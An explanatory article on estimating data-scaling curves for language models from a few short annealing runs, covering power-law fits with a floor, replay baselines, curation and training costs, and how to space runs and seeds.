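# Fitting Data-Scaling Curves from a Few Training Runs

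## What a data-scaling curve is and which decision it serves

Companies that build language models often want a model to do better in one domain, such as medicine or mathematics, and one way to improve it is to train it on more text from that domain. A company can filter this text out of ordinary web pages, buy it from a publisher, or pay for another model to write it. All of these options cost money, and the company has to commit most of it before knowing how much the text will improve the model. Developers use a data-scaling curve to try to predict that improvement earlier. The curve gives a model's performance, or the gain in performance, as a function of the amount of data from a source. To estimate it, a developer trains a few times on small but growing amounts of the data, fits a curve to the results, and extends the curve to amounts the developer does not yet have.

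*Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that wants a better model for drug discovery. Training takes billions of words, far more than the company's own documents contain, so it has to choose between filtering papers from PubMed (a database of medical literature), generating chemistry text with GPT-4, and buying expensive databases. Each of these is a data source, meaning that it yields text of a certain kind at a certain price. The company wants the source that will improve the model most for a fixed budget. Methods for finding the best mixture of sources can't help with this choice, because they require the company to already have data from every source.

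### Basic terms

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a training set of web text containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and there are usually billions of them. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large, general body of text. After each batch of text, the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the tokens in that batch more probable. The learning rate sets the size of that shift, and developers usually lower it towards zero by the end of a run.

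Validation loss measures how well the model predicts text that it did not train on. It is the average of −ln p over all tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, such as MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions cover dozens of school and professional subjects.

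A FLOP, the unit of computing work, is one addition or multiplication. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so training a model with 7 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens requires about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOPs. Generating text takes only about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token.

### The power law with a floor

The usual equation for loss as a function of data is a power law with a floor:

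L(n) = E + B n^(-β)

Here n is the amount of data and E is the floor, the loss that would remain for the given model and test however much of this data was added. Some floor is inevitable, since nobody could always guess the next word of a text. The coefficient B is the loss above the floor at n = 1, so its value depends on the unit used to count data. The exponent β sets how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks as n grows.

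Doubling the data multiplies B n^(-β) by 2^(-β). With β = 0.3 that factor is 0.81, so a doubling anywhere on the curve removes about 19% of the loss above the floor. Halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times the data. The table uses an invented curve with E = 1.8, B = 0.6 and β = 0.3, where n counts billions of tokens.

| Data (billion tokens) | Loss | Loss above the floor | Fall in total loss since the previous row | Marginal return (loss per further billion tokens) |
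|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.400 | 0.600 | | 0.180 |
| 2 | 2.287 | 0.487 | 4.7% | 0.073 |
| 4 | 2.196 | 0.396 | 4.0% | 0.030 |
| 8 | 2.122 | 0.322 | 3.4% | 0.012 |
| 16 | 2.061 | 0.261 | 2.8% | 0.0049 |
| 32 | 2.012 | 0.212 | 2.4% | 0.0020 |
| 64 | 1.972 | 0.172 | 2.0% | 0.0008 |

The loss above the floor falls by 19% in every row, while the total loss falls by less than 5%. Both ways of reporting the improvement are common. When *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the benefit of a doubling at "only a few percent", the percentage refers to the total loss.

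A buyer cares most about the last column, the marginal return: how much the loss falls for a little more data. It is the slope of the curve with the sign reversed. Differentiating L(n) makes the constant E drop out and leaves

−dL/dn = βB n^(-β-1)

which also equals β times the loss above the floor, divided by n. The return shrinks for two reasons, then. Less loss remains to remove, and each further billion tokens is a smaller fraction of what the model already has. With β = 0.3, ten times as much data cuts the marginal return to a twentieth. The floor does not appear in this formula, but it still matters in practice, because a developer who assumes the wrong floor will fit the wrong β and B.

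*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes a power law as a straight line on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic. When the loss has a floor E, this is true only of the loss above the floor. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log B − β log n, a line with slope −β. On a log-log plot of L itself, the steepness is β(L − E)/L, which shrinks as the loss approaches the floor. In the example, it falls from 0.075 at the start to 0.026 at 64 billion tokens, although β stays at 0.3. Over a short range the bend is hard to see, and a straight line through the first few points will predict too much improvement later.

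In practice, the floor has to be estimated from the fit. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, estimates one floor from all its runs and subtracts it before fitting separate exponents for data, parameters and compute. An error in that estimate distorts all three exponents. In the example, subtracting 1.6 instead of the true floor of 1.8 would make the apparent exponent fall from 0.23 at the start of the table to 0.14 at the end.

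The equation describes a curve that can only fall as n grows, but real curves sometimes rise. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects cases in which more data makes a model worse, sometimes permanently. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) treats such cases as exceptions, so it is reasonable to start by assuming a falling curve.

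### Loss, gain and cost

Three different curves go by similar names, and a developer who mixes them up can misjudge a purchase badly.

Most published scaling laws relate loss to the total number of tokens the model has trained on. Such a curve helps a developer decide how long to train, assuming the additional text resembles the text so far. It does not measure how much any particular source of text reduces the loss.

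That requires plotting gain against the number of tokens from the added source. The gain is how much better a run scores with the source than an otherwise identical run without it. Suppose a run on the ordinary data mix reaches a loss of 2.40, and one twice as long reaches 2.29. With medical text replacing part of the mix, the same two runs reach 2.38 and 2.25. The loss falls by 0.13 between the two medical runs, but most of that comes from longer training. The gain from the medical text is only 0.02 in the short run and 0.04 in the long one. Ostapenko and colleagues measured gains this way in annealing runs, which are short continuations of training from a saved model while the learning rate falls to zero.

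Unlike a loss curve, a gain curve also starts near zero, and it can stay there or rise and then fall. In the medical domain, Ostapenko and colleagues found that web text rephrased by a language model gave a larger gain than filtered web text in short runs, but then levelled off while the filtered text kept improving. They suspect that the rephrased text was too repetitive and would eventually do harm. Text with added instructions and questions did not beat the baseline on their main test.

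The decision to buy data depends on the gain for the money or compute used. If every token from a source has the same price c, a budget of m buys m/c tokens, and the loss above the floor becomes B c^β m^(-β). The price therefore changes only the coefficient and leaves the exponent the same. With β = 0.3, a source that costs ten times as much per token leaves twice as much loss above the floor for the same money, unless its text is better. The exponent also changes when money or compute does not grow in proportion to data. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), on models that search documents, reports an exponent of 0.206 for the number of training examples and 0.223 for the compute used to train on them. The two differ because compute grew a little more slowly than the number of examples in those experiments.

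Which costs one counts also matters. Ostapenko and colleagues plot their gains first against the cost of obtaining the data, then against the combined cost of obtaining it and training on it. The first measure suits a data set that will serve several models, since each must be trained anyway, while the second suits a single model with a single budget. Mohr and van Rijn call a curve that weighs performance against cost a "utility curve". It can fall while the model is still improving, once further examples cost more than the improvement is worth.

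Published cost figures are worth checking before they are used in such a curve. Ostapenko and colleagues estimate that generating 100 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model costs $500,000 to $1 million. Their footnote derives this from 1.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, a speed of 300 trillion FLOPs per second and a rent of $2 per processor-hour. But those inputs give about 13,000 processor-hours, or $26,000. Text generation often runs well below that speed, so the real cost is probably higher. Still, an error of twenty times or more in c would reverse most comparisons between sources.

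### History

Researchers were extrapolating data-scaling curves, which they called learning curves, long before large language models existed. In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, had to decide whether to spend three weeks training a new network for reading handwritten digits on 60,000 examples. They modelled the test error as a power-law decay to a floor and fitted it to results from three training sets, the largest with 12,000 examples. The fit predicted that with all 60,000 examples the new network would have less than half the error of the older one, and the full run came close to the prediction. At Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using training sets that roughly doubled at each step. Their exponents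 for language models were only 0.06 to 0.09, whereas theory had suggested 0.5 or 1. They obtained these values by choosing the best model size for each amount of data. When they kept the model size fixed in translation, the curve needed a floor and the exponents were 0.30 and 0.36, compared with about 0.13 when they used the best size at each step.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted the loss of language models as a pure power of the data, with an exponent of 0.095 and no floor, though they remarked that the loss must flatten out eventually. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a law with a floor and two variables, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

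L(N,D) = E + A N^(-α) + B D^(-β)

E stands for the unpredictability of the text itself. A N^(-α) is the loss from the model's limited size, and B D^(-β) is the loss from training on a finite amount of text. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these values fit the runs poorly.

For someone buying data for a model of fixed size, N is constant, so the two-variable law reduces to the power law with a floor of E + A N^(-α). With the original estimates, this floor is about 1.87 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1.77 for one with 70 billion. The data term B D^(-β) does not contain N, so under this law the same extra data lowers the loss of both models equally, and the larger model's loss stays about 0.10 lower.

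The law also helps explain why papers report such different exponents. For a model so large that its size no longer limits it, the steepness of the loss (with the floor included) on a log-log plot is 0.12 at 1 billion tokens and 0.08 at 10 billion. The exponent of 0.095 from Kaplan and colleagues lies between the two. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained on different text with different schedules, but the floor alone may account for much of the gap between 0.095 and 0.28.

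### Why one or two points are too few

Testing a source at a single data amount gives a developer a point estimate of the gain at that amount. It doesn't determine the slope, because curves of any steepness can pass through one point. Cortes and colleagues give an example with three classifiers, in which the one with the lowest error at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for anyone with more than 15,000. The rephrased medical text similarly led the filtered text in short runs, and a developer who had stopped there would have paid for the source that later fell behind.

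Two points determine the slope only if the floor is already known. The first two rows of the table show losses of 2.400 at 1 billion tokens and 2.287 at 2 billion. For any floor below 2.287, some B and β reproduce both losses exactly, and the forecasts differ widely depending on the floor.

| Assumed floor | Exponent β | Loss at 4 billion tokens | Loss at 64 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 2.180 | 1.80 |
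| 1.8 | 0.30 | 2.196 | 1.97 |
| 2.1 | 0.68 | 2.217 | 2.12 |

Going from 2 to 64 billion tokens would lower the loss by 0.17 to 0.49, depending on which of these curves is used. This problem was easier for Cortes and colleagues because their networks trained on the same examples many times. The training error rose towards the floor while the test error fell towards it, so the floor cancelled out of the difference between them. A language model usually trains on most of its text only once. Its training loss is therefore already an estimate of its test loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, so subtracting one from the other leaves nothing to fit.

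A third run at 4 billion tokens would determine the floor if measurements were exact, but the three candidate curves are only about 0.02 apart there, so an error of that size in one run is enough to change the forecast. The equation also has three unknowns, so it can pass exactly through almost any three falling losses that level off. That leaves no run to check whether the equation suits the source.

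## Measuring the gain from one data source with a series of short runs

Developers usually judge a data source with one annealing run on a mix that contains it. Ostapenko and colleagues repeat this test at six run lengths, each about twice the one before, to get a curve instead of a single estimate.

### The single annealing run

To test a new data set for its Llama 3 models, Meta took a model with 8 billion parameters halfway through its training and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, 30% from the new data set and 70% from the ordinary mix (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta was following Blakeney, Paul and colleagues, who had raised the share of selected domains at the end of training in *Does your data spark joy?* (2024). Meta preferred this single run because it is more efficient than fitting a scaling law for every small data set.

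Annealing a trained model also gives a clearer signal than training a small model from scratch, because the trained model already scores well above chance on hard tests such as MMLU. *Zyda-2* (2024), which documents a 5-trillion-token data set, reports that differences between data sets were clearer in a 2.7-billion-parameter model annealed for 40 billion tokens than in small models trained from scratch.

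The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, made the runs shorter still and called them microanneals. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training on roughly equal parts of maths data and general web text, with 19 such runs using only 130 billion tokens in total. One comparison was between TinyGSM, a set of synthetic school maths problems with solutions in Python code, and a rewrite of those problems in ordinary language. Before annealing, the model correctly answered 28.5% of 200 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. It scored 25.0% after training on the code version and 65.5% after training on the rewrite. The rewrite clearly helped, but the test does not establish that the code version did harm, because the fall of 3.5 points is only seven questions and could easily be due to chance.

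These figures compare the model before and after annealing, so they mix the effect of the source with the effect of annealing itself. Lowering the learning rate while training on almost any reasonable text improves a model. In the same OLMo 2 experiments, annealing on 50 billion tokens of the ordinary mix alone raised the average score on a group of multiple-choice tests from 69.6 to 74.0, and MMLU from 59.8 to 61.8.

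A replay baseline solves this problem. This is a second run of the same length that starts from the same saved model but trains only on the ordinary mix. It became standard practice with the next generation of these models. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a typical test trains one model on 5 billion tokens from the source plus 5 billion of web text, and compares it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Some of the paper's comparisons still use the score before annealing instead.

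With 5 billion tokens of CraneCode, a set of rewritten Python programs, the model gained 5.0 points on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, while a similar data set, SwallowCode, gave 10.3. With 12.5 billion tokens of CraneCode, the gain was 13.5. A developer who had seen only the first result might have dropped a useful source. But some of the rise from 5.0 to 13.5 may come from the longer run. Two web-only baselines in the same work scored 7.9 on HumanEval after 5 billion tokens and 16.0 after 10 billion, a difference about as large as that rise, although the two may have started from different saved models. To separate the effect of more CraneCode from that of longer training, a developer would need to test several amounts of data, each with its own baseline.

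### Six lengths, each with a baseline

Ostapenko and colleagues first trained a model with 7 billion parameters. Its ordinary data mix combined FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, with the non-web part of a larger collection called Dolma. They held the learning rate constant for about a trillion tokens and then lowered it to zero over another 336 billion. Halfway through that decline, after 1.18 trillion tokens in total, they saved a copy of the model. Every test run starts from this copy, at half the peak learning rate.

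Each run takes 10% of its tokens from the source and 90% from the ordinary mix, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The developers need a separate run for each length because a longer run's learning rate is still high when it reaches the shorter lengths. For example, after 4,000 steps, a 36,000-step run still has 89% of its starting learning rate, so its score at that point would be worse than that of a finished 4,000-step run.

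One step processes 256 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The processor time in the table assumes 10,000 tokens per second on each Nvidia H100 processor, the speed Ostapenko and colleagues report for their base model.

| Steps | All tokens (billion) | Source tokens n (billion) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Share of the series | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.9 × 10^20 | 1% | 58 |
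| 2,000 | 4.2 | 0.42 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 3% | 117 |
| 4,000 | 8.4 | 0.84 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 6% | 233 |
| 9,000 | 18.9 | 1.89 | 7.9 × 10^20 | 13% | 524 |
| 18,000 | 37.7 | 3.77 | 15.9 × 10^20 | 26% | 1,049 |
| 36,000 | 75.5 | 7.55 | 31.7 × 10^20 | 51% | 2,097 |
| 70,000 in all | 147 | | 61.7 × 10^20 | 100% | 4,078 |

In symbols, the gain from a data set D is

U(D) = S_base − S_D

where S_base is the score of the replay baseline and S_D the score of the run with the source. The main score is the Brier score on multiple-choice questions. For each question it takes the probability the model gives to every answer, subtracts 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, squares the differences and adds them up. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers scores 0.75. One that puts 70% on the right answer and 10% on each of the others scores 0.12. Since lower is better, a positive U means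 that the source helped. Readers of the original plots should take care here, because the paper's text at one point gives the opposite sign for an improvement.

The baseline has random error too. Two runs on the same mix end with slightly different scores if they use different random seeds, because the seed sets the order of the training batches. Ostapenko and colleagues averaged the baseline over two seeds but ran each source only once. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of σ, the gain has a standard deviation of √(σ² + σ²/2), or about 1.22σ. All sources share the same baseline at a given length, so its error shifts all their gains by the same amount. That error cancels when a developer compares two sources, so the difference between their gains has a standard deviation of 1.41σ.

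The gain also depends on what the ordinary mix already contains. The filter that Ostapenko and colleagues used classifies 28% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu as good medical text. If the ordinary mix consisted entirely of FineWeb-Edu, adding 10% of filtered medical text would raise the medical share only from 28% to about 35%. A purchased archive that the model has never seen would go from nothing to 10% of the mix, a much larger change. A small gain from filtered web text is therefore weak evidence about how much a new medical archive would help.

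### Results in medicine

In medicine, the main comparison was between filtered and rephrased web text. For the filtered text (MBF, for model-based filtering), Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters graded 500,000 documents for medical value on a scale up to 5. BERT, a much smaller model, learned to predict these grades and then scored the rest of the collection. Ostapenko and colleagues tried seven cut-offs between 2 and 5 and kept the documents scoring above 2.5, the cut-off that gave the best test results.

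For the rephrased text (WRAP, for Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), a model with 3 billion parameters rewrote a million documents in the style of a scholar, an encyclopedia, or questions and answers. The resulting source held 2.25 billion tokens of original documents and 2.78 billion of rewritten text. This is the source that led in the short runs and then fell behind the filtered text. (The ranking also depends on the format of the test questions.)

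Ostapenko and colleagues attribute the reversal to diversity. Rewriting one document several times produces more tokens but few new facts. The WRAP source drew its 5 billion tokens from a million documents, whereas the same amount of unaltered text would come from more than two million documents of that length. To test this, they counted n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. For every n they tried, the filtered text had a higher share of distinct n-grams and a higher entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the frequency of each n-gram. Entropy is high when a text uses many different phrases about equally often.

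Larger experiments also support the view that repetitive text is worse for training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared text from two generators of the same size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. When asked for maths problems with solutions, Qwen 3 followed the format every time, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began in exactly the same way. Only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions, yet models trained on its text averaged 16.55 over four kinds of prompt, compared with 14.49 for Qwen 3. SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text, so diversity may not be the only reason for the difference. The comparison used a single data amount, so it doesn't show whether the curve for repetitive text flattens earlier.

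The medical comparison has a more serious problem. The filtered source included every document that scored above 2.5, but the rephrased source drew only on documents that scored at least 5. When Ostapenko and colleagues trained on only the highest-scoring documents, without rephrasing, the model did worse than the replay baseline, and they suspected a lack of diversity there too. The narrow choice of documents may have caused some or all of the flattening that they attribute to WRAP. Rephrasing documents from the wider selection would show whether it did. Until someone does that, the result is evidence against this particular set of rephrased text, but only weak evidence about rephrasing in general.

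### Results in mathematics

Ostapenko and colleagues compared TinyGSM with its rewrite, TinyGSM-MIND, on the mathematical subjects of MMLU. TinyGSM tended to do better at small budgets, but the rewrite improved faster as the budget grew. The reversal was weaker than in medicine, but it shows that synthetic text can keep improving a model over the range they tested.

Repetition complicates this result too. TinyGSM contains only 1.8 billion tokens, so a run of 9,000 steps or more repeats some of it, and a run of 36,000 steps goes through it about four times. The rewrite has 6.5 billion tokens, nearly enough for the longest run. TinyGSM's slower improvement may therefore come from training on the same problems repeatedly, and newly generated problems of the same kind might follow a different curve.

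On other maths tests, including GSM8K, both sources produced large gains. This conflicts with the OLMo 2 microanneal in which the code version slightly lowered GSM8K scores. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the two groups used different base models and the OLMo 2 run used nearly half web text rather than 90% ordinary mix. The disagreement is a reason to run such tests on the model one intends to train.

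### The cost of the runs

A full series of runs for one source takes 70,000 steps, half of them in the longest run. The series uses 6.2 × 10^21 FLOPs and 147 billion tokens, about 12% as many tokens as were used for the base model. It takes 4,078 H100-hours, which cost about $8,000 at $2 an hour.

The baseline adds twice the cost of testing one source because it uses two seeds, but any number of sources can share it. Comparing two sources at all six lengths therefore takes the equivalent of four series, or 587 billion tokens. That is half as much training as the base model received, and it costs about $33,000. The cost depends largely on the source's share of the mix, because using n source tokens once at a share r requires a run of n/r tokens. At Llama 3's share of 30%, the longest run would need 25 billion tokens instead of 75 billion.

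Ostapenko and colleagues also count the compute needed to obtain the data. If T is the number of tokens in a run and the run uses each source token once, so that n = rT, the total cost is

K = aT + n (c_s + k c_n) / (1 + k)

The first term is the training compute, where a is 6 FLOPs times the number of parameters. The second is the curation compute, where c_s is the compute needed to find one token of original text, k is the number of tokens generated from it, and c_n is the compute needed to generate each one, about 2 FLOPs per parameter of the generator. For filtered text, k is zero, so the curation compute is n c_s.

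The cost of finding original text has two parts:

c_s = R c_B + C/m

R is the number of tokens the filter must read to find one good token, c_B is the cost of reading a token, C is the one-time cost of building the filter, and m is the number of original tokens found. R is 22 for medical documents that score at least 5. It should be about 3.6 at the cut-off of 2.5, which 28% of documents pass. Because C is fixed, the average cost per token found falls as m grows.

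The next table applies these formulas to the four sources, leaving out C. BERT is assumed to have 110 million parameters, the size of its standard version. GPT-3.5, which wrote the TinyGSM problems, is assumed to have 175 billion, the figure Ostapenko and colleagues also assume. At a 10% share, training on one source token means training on ten tokens in all, which takes 420 billion FLOPs.

| Source | Curation per source token (billion FLOPs) | Compared with training |
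|---|---|---|
| Filtered medical text | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| Rephrased medical text (WRAP) | 5.5 | 1.3% |
| TinyGSM-MIND | 105 | 25% |
| TinyGSM | 350 | 83% |

For the medical sources, almost all the compute goes to training, so plotting their gains against total compute gives nearly the same curves as plotting them against the number of tokens. The table also casts doubt on the stated reason for ending the WRAP series at 18,000 steps, the method's high cost. By this formula, generating the missing tokens would have taken less than 1% of the compute of the 36,000-step run.

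FLOPs are a poor guide to cost, however, because processors generate text far less efficiently than they train on it. The base model trained at 10,000 tokens per second on each H100, or about 420 trillion FLOPs per second. Meta reached 430 trillion in its largest training run, which was 43% of the processor's theoretical maximum. Niklaus and colleagues list a data set of 400 billion tokens that took a 70-billion-parameter model about 352,000 H100-hours to generate, which is 44 trillion FLOPs per second, or a little over 4% of the maximum. On these figures, a FLOP of generation costs nearly ten times as much as a FLOP of training. Generation for TinyGSM would then cost about eight times as much as training, although it uses fewer FLOPs.

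This also explains the gap between the $500,000 to $1 million that Ostapenko and colleagues give for generating 100 billion tokens and the $26,000 that the calculation in their footnote gives. The footnote assumes 300 trillion FLOPs per second on an A100, an older Nvidia processor with a theoretical maximum of 312 trillion, but no one generates text at that speed. At the efficiency of the data set that Niklaus and colleagues list, the job would cost about $560,000 on A100s, or $176,000 on H100s at the same hourly price. The range in the footnote is therefore plausible for A100s, although the footnote's calculation does not produce it.

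Smaller generators cost less to run, and Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from generators above about 1 billion parameters for most kinds of rewriting. They produced 486 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in about 14,700 H100-hours. At that rate, 100 billion tokens cost about $6,000, which is less than one series of annealing runs. A developer can therefore generate the data first and run tests only to decide whether to train on it.

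### What remains untested

Ostapenko and colleagues draw fitted curves and extend them with dotted lines, but they report no error for the fits and don't check a curve fitted to the shorter runs against a longer one. They still state that rankings at the largest scale can be inferred reliably from those at smaller scales. They could have checked this without further training by leaving out the 36,000-step results, fitting the remaining five and comparing the forecast with the measured score. WRAP can't be checked this way at 36,000 steps because it has no run of that length. No experiment has tested their expectation that more WRAP text would eventually do harm.

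Using one seed per source is another weakness. Ostapenko and colleagues acknowledge that chance affects the short runs most, and that a few outliers can distort the fitted coefficients. Seed noise matters less when the gain is large. In a set of 72 runs, Niklaus and colleagues found that scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points between seeds, while synthetic text raised them by about 5 points. One run is enough to detect a gain of that size, but it is much less useful for locating a crossover, where the difference between two sources is zero by definition and noise alone can make either one appear better.

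The 10% share may also affect the results. Ostapenko and colleagues chose it by testing filtered medical text and then used it for every source, which could favour the filtered text. A fixed share also bends the gain curve, since the ordinary data grows along with the source. Other experiments differ in how sensitive their results were to the share. In OLMo 2, about 200 million tokens of maths data gave a GSM8K score of 63.5% when they made up 35% of the run and 61.0% when they made up about 12%, a difference of five questions. Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90% in models trained from scratch and got the best results between 60% and 80%. *KletterMix* (2026), a paper on German training data, compares five annealing runs of 12 billion tokens that start from one saved Olmo 3 model and differ only in the share of the new data. Repeating such runs at several lengths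 would show whether the ranking of two sources depends on the share.

The choice of saved model probably affects the curve too. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) grouped training examples by when a reference model learned them. It then resumed training from models saved 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, giving extra weight to one group at a time. The most useful examples were those the reference model had learned near the point where training resumed, so the best data changed as training went on. Ostapenko and colleagues tested only one starting point, late in training. Model size can matter as well. Annealing on the GSM8K training questions improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 24% on that benchmark but did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter version.

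The longest run used 7.5 billion source tokens, but Ostapenko and colleagues give the example of buying 100 billion. Predicting the value of that purchase means extending the curve to 13 times the largest amount in the fit. If the source made up 10% of the annealing data, using all 100 billion tokens once would take an annealing run of a trillion tokens, almost as long as the base model's entire training.

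## Choosing which runs to pay for

Extending a curve far beyond the measured runs magnifies every error in them. How much depends largely on which runs the developer chose.

### How many data amounts, and how far apart

The practical minimum is four data amounts, because three runs leave nothing to check the equation against. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size at four lengths covering a 16-fold range, and Ostapenko and colleagues used six lengths covering a 36-fold range. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected the losses of 485 published models, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them and tested the laws on the largest models of each family. They call five models a safe number. But their fits use losses from many points in each model's training, so five models provide more information than five final losses would.

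They leave open how best to space the runs, but one can calculate the effect of spacing for the power law with a floor. In this example, the curve has E = 1.8, B = 0.6 and β = 0.3, with n in billions of tokens, and the developer wants to predict the loss at 256 billion tokens. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast for five sets of runs, calculated with the usual first-order formula for a least-squares fit. The calculation assumes that the equation is right and that every measured loss has a random error with the same standard deviation σ.

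| Runs (billion tokens) | Total tokens (billion) | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Six, evenly spaced from 8 to 32 on a log scale | 107 | 9.7σ |
| Three: 1, 5.7 and 32 | 39 | 3.1σ |
| Six in equal steps from 1 to 32 | 99 | 2.9σ |
| Six doublings: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 63 | 2.6σ |
| Six, each four times the last, from 0.03 to 32 | 43 | 1.2σ |

With σ = 0.008, a realistic value for small models, the six runs at successive doublings predict the loss to within about 0.021. This is accurate enough to be useful, because the loss falls by 0.098 between 32 and 256 billion tokens. The six runs between 8 and 32 billion tokens cost 70% more, and their error of 0.077 is nearly as large as that fall. Three runs spread across the whole range give a third of that error and cost about a third as much.

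The range matters this much because the floor can be estimated only from the bend in the curve when it is plotted against the logarithm of n. The height of the bend grows roughly with the square of the number of doublings, while the noise stays the same, so going from two doublings to five makes the bend about six times larger relative to the noise.

Geometric spacing, in which each run uses a fixed multiple of the previous run's tokens, improves the forecast only slightly compared with equal steps. Its main advantage is that it costs 36% less. Equal steps put four of the six runs above 13 billion tokens, where runs are expensive and their losses are close together.

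The run of 0.03 billion tokens in the last row of the table costs almost nothing, but using it assumes that the equation holds for very short runs, and often it doesn't. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their law fit worst on the runs with the least compute. Making the longest run 30 to 100 times as long as the shortest seems a sensible compromise.

### Whether to repeat runs with other seeds

The value of 0.008 for σ comes from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed training, quotes a similar figure of at most 0.011 over four seeds for 134-million-parameter models. Its own results use one seed per configuration, which is common because of the cost. The noise also depends on the length of the run. In experiments with a tiny model, *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026)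 found that the variation between seeds fell quickly as the training set grew.

Giving the source run and its baseline the same data order probably wouldn't cancel most of this noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation was still 0.0076 when only the initial parameters differed, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Even a small disturbance in training is enough to produce most of the variation. With five runs each, these figures are uncertain by about a third, so the differences between them mean little.

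Benchmark scores can be much noisier than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order was fixed. Runs that share most of their training should vary less. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes three continuations of one 1.6-billion-parameter model, each covering the last 10% of training with different data. The average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although single tasks varied by up to 0.9. Annealing runs also start from a shared model, so their average scores may be similarly stable.

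One seed can be enough to rank two sources but still give a poor estimate of the difference between them. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two versions of a web data set using five seeds each and a model with 400 million parameters. The average scores on Core, a combined benchmark, were 0.154 and 0.142. The lowest score for the better version was above the highest for the other, so any single pair of runs would have ranked the versions correctly. But with standard deviations of nearly 0.004, the difference measured from one pair would typically be off by about 0.005, or 40% of the true difference. That error matters when the difference is a point on a gain curve.

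Choshen and colleagues recommend training more models of different sizes rather than repeating the same ones. The choice is closer for data amounts. Running 1, 5.7 and 32 billion tokens twice each takes 77 billion tokens and gives a forecast error of 2.2σ, which is slightly better than the six doublings for the number of tokens used. But six different amounts can also reveal that the equation is wrong, which repeats can't do.

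If the developer repeats a run, repeating the longest one improves the forecast most. In the series of six doublings, the longest run uses 32 billion tokens, and an error of 0.01 in its loss moves the forecast by 0.019. A second seed for that run would reduce the forecast error from 2.6σ to 2.1σ but raise the total cost by half. A second seed for the shortest run hardly improves the forecast, but it costs very little and gives at least a rough idea of σ.

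### Whether checkpoints can replace runs

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A run of 32 billion tokens passes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion, so scoring the checkpoints saved at those points instead of training five shorter models would save about half the cost.

Choshen and colleagues recommend fitting to losses from throughout each run, which predicted the loss of the largest models substantially better than using only losses from the end. They advise leaving out only the beginning. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, the error was above 15% of the loss with all checkpoints and fell to between 4% and 10% without those from the first 10 billion tokens.

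Ostapenko and colleagues needed a separate run for each length because a checkpoint from a longer run still has a high learning rate, so it is not equivalent to a finished shorter run. Most developers have used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave over the planned length of the run. Halfway through, the rate is still about half its peak.

Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on one schedule of about 130 billion tokens and used losses measured partway through as the results for shorter runs. Those losses were too high, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend extra compute mainly on model size. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues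 recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times.

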